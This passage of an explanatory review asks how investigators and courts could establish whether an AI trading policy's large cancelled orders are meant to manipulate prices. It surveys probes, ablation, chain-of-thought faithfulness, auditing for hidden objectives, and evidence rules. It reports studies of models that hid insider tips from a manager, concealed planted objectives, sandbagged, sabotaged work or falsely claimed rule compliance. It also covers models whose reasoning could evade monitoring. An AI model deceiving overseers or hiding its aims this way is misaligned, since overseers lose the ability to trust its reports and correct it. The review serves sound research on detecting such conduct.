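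| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well on the agent's route, and their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across five sets. A single random direction could therefore be a misleading control.

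In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in their network's memory without using probes, and classified 59 as path channels. In these channels, a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a certain direction. To ablate a channel, they erased what it had stored and let the network recompute it from the current view of the board. This removed long-term plans but kept short-term information.

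| Channels ablated | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that erasing more channels does not fully explain the large fall. In another test, the researchers edited activations to force a different move. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for editing along a probe's directions. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A failed edit along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the information.

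They also traced how the network builds its plans. Some connections copy a path from one square to the next, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles send negative values back along a path and erase it. The network has thus learned part of a model of what its moves do, although nobody trained it to predict their effects. The same mechanisms appeared in four other separately trained networks. Training on profit alone could likewise produce a policy that predicts the effects of its orders, as explanation A requires.

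The evidence about aims is weaker. Bush and colleagues' steered agent took a worse route but still put the boxes on the targets, so the edits changed its route but not its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network learned a value function that differs from the training reward. The reward deducted 0.1 for each step, but the path channels do not record a path's length. The network usually chooses the shorter path because the two ends of that path meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one.

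The network's preference for fewer steps is real, but it comes from how the search works and not from any internal quantity for the number of steps. An observer would naturally have concluded that the network was trying to save steps. A trading policy could similarly store "display, buy, cancel" as a plan without any internal quantity for the fall in price. Finding such a plan would be evidence about whether the policy intended to cancel the order when it placed it, but would not show what the plan was for.

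Work on larger models has tested goals less directly. The patches in Arghal and colleagues' maze study changed a language model's information about the maze but left its instruction to reach the goal unchanged. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* removes a direction from the activations of language-model agents and tracks the effect on their later play. This tests whether the agents use a representation, but that representation could equally be a goal or a belief about the other players.

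### When other parts compensate

An ablation can have little effect even if it removes something important. A standard example uses GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which are parts that copy information between words, help produce the answer "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing them as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

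*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that one layer could compensate for the loss of another. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and so might have explained the compensation.

Two papers from 2026 explain the compensation differently. Gong and colleagues treat the eight heads as dormant backups. They identify backups by measuring how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the three main heads are removed. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network.

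Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some parts of a network always push against others, and an ablation merely removes what they were pushing against. They edited neurons that carry a language model's verdict on whether a statement is true, using a scale λ on which 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later part r then followed a straight line:

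E(λ) = own + γ · λ

"Own" is what r contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly r responds to the signal. A negative γ makes r a counterweight. If the main part contributes 3λ and a counterweight contributes −λ, the total is 2 in the normal network (λ = 1) and 0 after the signal is removed (λ = 0). The measured change is therefore 2, although the main part was contributing 3.

Across four language models, 68 of 81 later parts responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. Lines fitted to the responses at signal values of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results halfway between, whereas the response of a backup that switched on would stay flat and then jump. In GPT-2 Small, however, only seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach followed this pattern, so some parts may still work differently.

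If a policy keeps displaying large orders after an investigator ablates its price estimate, the estimate may still have mattered before the ablation. The investigator should look for parts of the policy whose influence grows after the ablation, and test the estimate's signal at several strengths as well as removing it.

### When patching opens an unused route

The opposite error is to find an effect that the network does not normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network of three internal units:

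h = (x, 0, x), and output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input x, and the signal travels through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the investigator runs the network with x = 1 and patches in activations from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patched direction therefore appears to be where the network stores its input, although the patch didn't change the third unit, which carries the signal.

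Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when they trained a direction to switch the model's answer between the two names. Patching along it in one layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer did not reduce the preference. When they removed the part of the direction with no connection to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction elsewhere in the network kept nearly all its effect in the same test, so patching along a direction can also locate information that the model uses.

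Researchers disagree about whether such effects are illusions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that Wu and colleagues reject the dormant-pathway interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead ask when patching part of a layer's state at a given position can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

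In six small language models, directions trained to change the answer had significantly more effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. For one verb in a film review, the learned direction produced 86% of the effect of switching the entire review, compared with 9% for patching the verb's whole state. Training directions to match the whole-state effect instead removed most of the excess, which had come from rewarding the largest possible effect.

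An investigator who trains a direction to stop the 200-contract displays will therefore probably find one, whether or not the policy normally uses it. It would be safer to derive the direction from market situations that differ in how prices respond, without using the policy's orders, and then compare its effect with the effect of patching the whole state. That comparison does not catch every error. In the three-unit network, the misleading patch and the whole-state patch both give 5, and the error can be detected only by removing the disconnected part.

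### General damage and rival circuits

The policy might also stop placing large orders because an edit has damaged it in general. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. So ablating the neurons that hold a price estimate could also disrupt the policy's record of its own inventory. Displaying a large order, buying, and then cancelling the large order takes more steps than posting an ordinary quote, so it may be the first behaviour to fail.

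Gong and colleagues used a stricter control for this than a random edit. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the real set. Removing the 16 closest matches did not reveal the backups. For a trading policy, the investigator would look for unrelated edits that reduce profit from ordinary trading by the same amount, and check whether the large displays persist.

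A successful ablation also does not establish that only one mechanism explains the behaviour, because several explanations can fit the same experimental results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit (a set of parts that together produce a behaviour) measures the ablation's effect on the inputs tested, but is "not yet a unique localisation".

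Suppose a policy displays the large order either when it forecasts a price fall or when it detects a thin book. One investigator restores the displays by patching in only the forecast and concludes that explanation A is correct. Another restores them by patching in only the thin-book signal and concludes that they are a reflex (explanation C). These conclusions imply different purposes for the same behaviour. Removing each signal separately and then both together would show that either is enough to produce the order, but it would not single out one of them as the reason for an order placed when both were present.

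### Editing the price estimate behind the 200-contract order

Suppose a probe has found an internal estimate of how far the price will fall if the policy displays 200 contracts for sale. No published study appears to have edited such an estimate in a trading policy, so the results below are predictions from the three explanations.

The policy has to buy 10 contracts, and unwanted trades in the large order cost 3 ticks on average. If a policy of type A estimates that the price will fall by e ticks after it displays a large sell order, it expects to gain 10e − 3 ticks by displaying one. Reversing the estimate means editing the network so that it predicts a rise after a large sell order and a fall after a large buy order. The policy then expects to gain 10e − 3 ticks by displaying a large buy order, if the costs are the same on both sides.

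| Estimated fall after a large sell order | Expected gain from a large sell order | Expected gain from a large buy order | Prediction under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ticks (normal) | 17 | −23 | Large sell order |
| 1 tick | 7 | −13 | Large sell order |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | No large order |
| −1 tick | −13 | 7 | Large buy order |
| −2 ticks (reversed) | −23 | 17 | Large buy order |

The reversal would be particularly informative because it should make the policy lose money. In the simulator, a large buy order still raises the price, so training on profit would not have reinforced displaying one before a purchase. The investigator must check that the policy still buys the 10 contracts afterwards. If it sells instead, the edit may only have triggered its usual selling routine.

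A policy may still be planning even if it keeps displaying large sell orders after its market estimate is reversed. Its training may never have included a reversed market, and the rest of the network may not handle such an estimate sensibly. Setting the estimate to zero is a less unusual change, so it should be tried first.

Explanations B and C both predict that the displays will survive either edit. Two more edits separate them:

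| Edit | A: aimed at the price | B: ordinary quote | C: trained reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price response set to zero | Large orders stop | Continue, perhaps larger | Continue |
| Price response reversed | Large orders change side | Stay on the same side | Stay on the same side |
| Estimated chance of the order trading set to zero | Continue, because the risk has gone | Stop, because the profit came from trades | Continue |
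| Thin-book signal removed, price estimate held at its normal value | Continue | Mostly continue | Stop, if that signal is the trigger |

Under B, where the policy is an honest seller, its orders may grow when the estimated price response is set to zero, because it would no longer expect its own offers to depress the price. Editing the estimate in small steps would also show whether forecasting a larger fall causes more or fewer displays, which a probe alone cannot establish.

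As in the behavioural tests, A is well supported only if the policy's other trading continues normally when the large orders stop. Edits of the same size to unrelated estimates must also leave the large orders alone. Several other results would settle nothing:

- The large orders continue, but a probe can still recover the price estimate from later layers, so the edit did not remove it.
- The large orders stop only for a direction that the investigator trained to stop them, and patching the whole state has no such effect.
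- Random directions of the same size stop the large orders about as often.

If the policy stores its next steps as the Sokoban networks do, an investigator could test the intent to cancel in a similar way, by replacing the planned cancellation with a plan to leave the order in the book. On the earlier figures, an order left there has a 30% chance of trading and an expected result of −40 ticks, so a policy of type A should no longer place it. A market maker for which a trade is a good outcome should still place it.

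Results from these tests are usually averaged over many market situations, but an accusation concerns particular orders. Joshi and colleagues treat what would have happened in one case as a separate question that needs stronger evidence. When the firm has saved the policy's inputs and memory, the investigator can rerun the decision behind each suspect order with only the price estimate changed. If this change stops 85 of 100 suspect orders, the other 15 still need an explanation.

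## Models' own accounts of their reasons, and audits where the true aim is known

Jurors in the spoofing trials heard what orders traders had placed and what they had said about them. An ordinary reinforcement-learning policy outputs only orders, so investigators have no such statements to examine. Some trading policies are now language models, however, and many of these write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is the closest thing to a trader's messages that a learned policy produces.

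A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the action. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can be unfaithful. A model may arrive at an answer first and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, but not describe that computation in the text. Or it may carry its real reasoning in details of wording that a human reader would miss. A trading model might therefore write that it offered 200 contracts to reduce its inventory when it actually placed the order because it expected the price to fall.

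### How often the stated reasons include the real one

Researchers can measure the faithfulness of a chain of thought when they know what changed the model's answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option, and select the cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Young compares the results with those of Chen and colleagues, who tested two models in 2025. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a similar test and also included models without special training in reasoning.

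| Study | Model | Cases in which the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek model without reasoning training | 7% |
| Young | 12 reasoning models | 39.7% to 89.9% |

The two scores for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that these rates depend on the test as well as the model. They also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. An investigator should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the explanation a user would see.

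Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints to earn reward, the models mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. Training a language model to trade for profit could likewise reinforce large displayed orders for their effect on the price without making the model any more likely to write about that effect.

A model's failure to mention an aim is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks that aim. Suppose a model mentions the price effect in 40% of the cases where that effect is its reason for placing an order, and never otherwise. Silence is then 60% as likely under explanation A (the model displays the order to lower the price) as under its rivals. If A started at 50%, silence would lower its probability only to 37.5%. A mention of the price effect is stronger evidence, but its meaning depends on its role in the reasoning, since an honest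 seller might also mention the effect as a cost to keep down.

Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Davies and Bearman add that it can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions, but the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so, and OpenAI has not seen it hide reasoning inside unrelated text.

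### Testing an explanation by its predictions

A model's explanation can be useful even if it is incomplete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations helped other models to predict what the first model would do in a slightly different case. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the decision for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

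NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction error that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Models' explanations of their own answers were more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that asking the model itself can reveal something an outside observer would miss.

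However, 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

The cases covered health, business and ethics, not trading, but the method would suit the 200-contract order. If a model explains the order as an ordinary offer, the model should still place it when other traders ignore the order. If the model stops, its explanation was wrong or incomplete, even if it sounded sincere.

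### The simulated insider trader

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager at a fictional firm and sent it a tip about an unannounced merger. It traded on the tip and hid the source from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes the same behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that the report should omit the tip "to maintain plausible deniability", and it later told the manager that the trade had just been lucky.

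That would be close to a confession from a human trader. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examined what it establishes about a model by rerunning the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The manager, Amy, asks whether the trader received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer "No" before it chose any words. This matters because language models normally pick their words partly at random, so a model that favours the true answer can still occasionally give a false one.

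As a counterfactual test, one version had Amy already know about the tip, so a denial could not mislead her. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma, and 13 for Qwen, when Amy did not know. That is evidence that the possibility of misleading her contributed to the denial. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question:

| Wording of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
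|---|---|---|
| Positive | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negative | 8 points | 1 point |

In another experiment, the models were told to maximise returns, and concealment either preserved the trade's gains or forfeited them. A model that concealed for the sake of returns should conceal less when doing so loses money. With positively worded questions, the instruction increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 when it forfeited them. Qwen's concealment increased by 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard. It is still a reason not to assume that a model acts in order to achieve the objective in its prompt.

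Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments establishes a deceptive aim that originated in the model, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. But a model can have a purpose that it did not originate. If a prompt asks a trading model to push the price down, and the model chooses its orders because they will do so, then lowering the price is the model's purpose.

Shkolnikov also asked the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical across runs, so each model's internal state was the same in every run and no run could contain its own choice. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. If the prompt specified the secret choice beforehand, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%.

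An investigator who asked a model why it had placed an order last week would face the same problem, because the model might produce a reason that played no part in the decision. The investigator should therefore rely on reasoning the model wrote before the order and be wary of later accounts, as the judge in Pacilio's case was.

### Reasoning recorded beside the order

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading simulator that stores a model's reasoning, its statement about compliance and its order separately. A program then checks the order against fixed rules. In one session, a rule modelled on China's stock market barred trades more than 10% away from the previous close. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule.

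The compliance statement alone would have misled a reader, but the record does not show that the model intended to break the rule. The model wrote down the fact that made the order unlawful, which would be odd if it was trying to hide that fact, and it may simply have failed to apply the rule. Luo and colleagues say that their benchmark does not infer intent from an invalid order. Prices in the simulator also follow a preset path, so no order could move them.

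Stated reasons can also mislead whoever checks the trades. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues asked four models to audit 256 of these recorded orders, half of which broke a rule or exceeded the trader's resources. Claude Fable wrongly approved 6.25% of the bad orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's reasoning and compliance statement, it approved 14.84%. Explicitly instructing it to check the order reduced this rate to 1.56%. The evidence of an effect was much weaker for the other three models. An auditor might therefore do better to judge the orders before reading the explanation.

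The same paper tested four language models as market monitors on generated records. They scored between 74.9% and 83.5% at detecting spoofing, measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect detector. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 100% after training on 900 labelled examples. But the label "spoofing" meant only that a program had generated a pattern of large cancelled orders, so detecting that pattern does not establish a purpose.

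### Blind audits of planted aims

Researchers can test how often investigators correctly identify a model's aim by training a model to have a particular aim and asking people who have not been told what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents describing flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to conceal this objective.

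Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways designed to make it reveal its objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into interpretable features. Because the fourth team lacked both kinds of access, its failure does not show whether the internals or the data mattered more.

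Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with automated auditors. A single auditor found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to success. In one run, the auditor used an interpretability tool and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The developers had used this game while improving the auditors, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

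In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of targets. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in 56 models. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

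With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the network's activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the continuation tool reached 86.6%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they made results slightly worse. Steering a model towards honesty cut success to 22.3% overall, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

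Interpretability tools helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, conversation alone revealed this behaviour in one of 16 runs, and adding sparse autoencoders increased this to eight. But the continuation tool found it in 15. Questioning has an advantage here because language models produce text about almost anything. An auditor cannot ask an ordinary trading policy to continue a sentence, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the value of interpretability for such a policy.

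### Audits that include innocent models

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, as did the model in the auditing game by Marks and colleagues. These audits can therefore measure how often an auditor misses an aim, but not how often an auditor reports one in a model that has none. Courts that ask for a method's error rate would need both figures.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One group trained two models to sandbag and three harmless ones with odd habits, and another group had to tell them apart. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. In a second phase, when they could train the models further, they classified two correctly.

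The auditors did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). They examined three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and some wrote about their sabotage in their reasoning.

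The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but its overall summary omitted them, and neither saboteur stood out in average scores over about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found these two by reading the most suspicious conversations. An audit of a trading policy could fail in the same way if the policy manipulates the price only in thin markets and the auditor averages over every market the policy trades in.

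| Audit | Models with a planted aim or behaviour | Harmless models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 0 | Three of four teams succeeded |
| Anthropic's automated auditor | 1 | 0 | 13% of runs, or 42% with pooled findings |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 0 | 35.5% of runs with conversation, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 | 3 | One of five correct, three false accusations |
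| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 2 | 3 | Two of five correct |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | Five of five correct |

These samples are too small to give reliable error rates. An audit that clears two out of two harmless models could still have a false-positive rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. In a larger test in *RSI Control* (2026), an automated auditor named the installed objective in a third of the models that had one and wrongly flagged 36% of harmless models.

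Auditors may do better when they know what to look for. Given a description of a behaviour, another of Anthropic's agents built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Spoofing investigators also know the suspected aim from the start, whereas the auditors in *AuditBench* had to work out what to look for.

### Deception probes

In the study by Taylor and colleagues, probes trained to detect deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms on harmless models. The auditors had trouble deciding when to trust the probes.

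*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents that had sometimes falsified information. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, so it almost always ranked a falsified record above an honest one. But when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the falsified records, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even at the 2% rate, a record with 20 neutral turns would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

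The probe is also limited as evidence of intent because it read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed the records, which a Gemini model had written. It could therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but not the internal state of the model that wrote it.

### Aims that nobody planted

Success at finding planted aims may not carry over to aims that arise by accident in training. In *AuditBench*, the method of planting mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small, interpretable part of a network, which may make those behaviours easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that sandbagging that wasn't planted could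 be easier or harder to detect, because the model might reveal its motives in its written reasoning or might adapt to resist the auditors.

A policy trained on profit would lack some of the clues that helped in these audits. Auditors searching its training data would find only market records and a reward for profit, with no documents describing its aim. They also could not compare it with a version from before it acquired that aim, unless the developers had saved copies during training.

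Most of these audits were also about what a model does, while the dispute about the 200-contract order is about why the policy does it. An auditor who reported that a policy displays large orders and cancels them would meet the standard of *AuditBench*, but would not have distinguished a plan to lower the price (A) from a trained reflex (C). The game by Marks and colleagues is closer to this problem because its hidden objective explained many separate habits.

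No published audit appears to have tested investigators on trading policies whose purposes were known. Such a test would need policies of all three types that place similar orders. For A, researchers could build a planner that explicitly forecasts how the price will respond to its orders and uses that forecast to choose them. For B, they could train a market maker in a market where other traders ignore displayed orders, so that it profits only from fills. For C, they could use a fixed list of actions like Mizuta's. Investigators would have to classify the policies without knowing how many were of each type. To show with 95% confidence that their method wrongly accuses fewer than 5% of honest policies, they would have to clear 59 honest policies without a mistake.

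## Admitting such evidence in court, and whose purpose it would prove

A US federal judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the result, so a blind trial on policies of known purpose would matter in court as well as in research. Even reliable evidence about a policy would not establish which person or firm, if any, had the guilty state of mind.

### The tests for expert evidence

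Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. This standard is the same in civil and criminal trials because it governs whether evidence is admitted, not the verdict. A criminal jury can therefore hear about a method that the judge considers only probably reliable, but it still needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

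In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider when assessing an expert's method: whether it can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. A method can do badly on one of these and still be admissible. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

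| Consideration | Counterfactual test | Probe | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test it? | Yes, by predicting the policy's response before changing the market | Yes, on situations the probe has not seen | Yes, by predicting which orders an edit will stop |
| Error rate for conclusions about purpose | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Standards | None for choosing scenarios or simulated traders | Common controls, but no required set | Common controls, but no agreed type of edit |
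| What researchers broadly accept | A change in the market altered the policy's behaviour | The network contains certain information | An edit altered the policy's behaviour |

The counterfactual test has the best chance of admission. Suppose a policy displays its 200-contract sell order in 40% of thin-book situations, but in only 4% when other traders ignore the order. An expert can describe that experiment in plain terms, and the other side can repeat it with different simulated traders. The opinion that other traders' reactions contributed to the displays needs little inference beyond the data. To conclude that the policy displayed the order to lower the price (explanation A), the expert must also rule out a trained reflex (explanation C) that the change in the traders' behaviour happened to switch off.

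An expert who relies on a probe may quote the wrong error rate. A probe might predict the price fall to within half a tick in 90% of new situations, but that figure doesn't measure the error rate of the claim that the policy acts on the forecast. A judge could therefore admit testimony about the probe's accuracy and exclude testimony that the policy acts on the forecast. The judge could also forbid a label such as "deception probe", since Rule 403 allows the exclusion of evidence that is much more likely to mislead a jury than to inform it.

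Ablation tests what the policy uses, but investigators have many edits to choose from. If someone tries 100 irrelevant edits, and each has a 5% chance of stopping the large orders by accident, about five will appear to work. An expert should therefore disclose every edit tried, including the failures, and ideally name the decisive one in advance.

The unknown error rates are the most serious weakness of all three methods. *Daubert* sets no maximum rate, so a judge could admit the evidence and leave the jury to weigh it. But without a blind trial on policies of known purpose, the judge would have little basis for deciding whether to admit it.

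In criminal cases, Rule 704(b) also forbids experts to give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the offence requires. A policy cannot be a defendant, so an expert could probably testify about what the policy's orders were for, but not that the trader who ran it shared that purpose. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed an expert to testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying, because this was not an opinion about the defendant herself. By the same reasoning, an expert might testify that most developers who see certain test results understand what the large orders do.

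### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it is unclear how it applies when someone offers an AI system's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a person who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. The committee, which Judge Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's standards to such output.

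The draft has stalled. It went out for public comment in August 2025 and received two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The Department of Justice argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover AI evidence, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

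As of December 2026, Rule 707 is not law. In May the committee revised the draft but declined to send it out for a second round of comment. Its parent committee took the same view in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

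Adopting the draft rule would make little difference to an expert who ran a counterfactual test, a probe or an ablation, because Rule 702 already governs experts who rely on AI. It could matter if a prosecutor offered an automated auditor's verdict on a policy through an employee who had only started the program. Under the revised draft, the prosecutor would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the auditor reached its verdict. In the accompanying note, Furman suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and whether independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the output unless validation studies show a low error rate. One auditor wrongly flagged 36% of harmless models in a recent test, which is too many to qualify for that exception.

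Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes using the hearsay rule instead (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true, and at present only a person's statement counts. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI systems and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. Furman's committee had doubted that hearsay law would help, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

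One hearsay exception admits a person's statement of a present intention or plan, but generally not a later recollection of it. By analogy, a court could admit the reasoning that a trading language model wrote before placing an order and exclude the explanation it gave a week later, which is less reliable.

### Weights, logs and training records

An expert can apply these methods only with the right material, and a single trading firm may not hold all of it.

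| Material | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Order and message records | Measuring fill rates, cancellation times and reactions to partial trades |
| The network's weights (its trained numbers) and the code that runs it | Counterfactual tests, probes and ablations |
| The policy's inputs and memory at each decision | Rerunning the decision behind a particular order |
| Training data, reward code and saved earlier versions | Finding out why training reinforced the large displays |
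| Test reports, emails and approvals | Establishing what people knew, and when |

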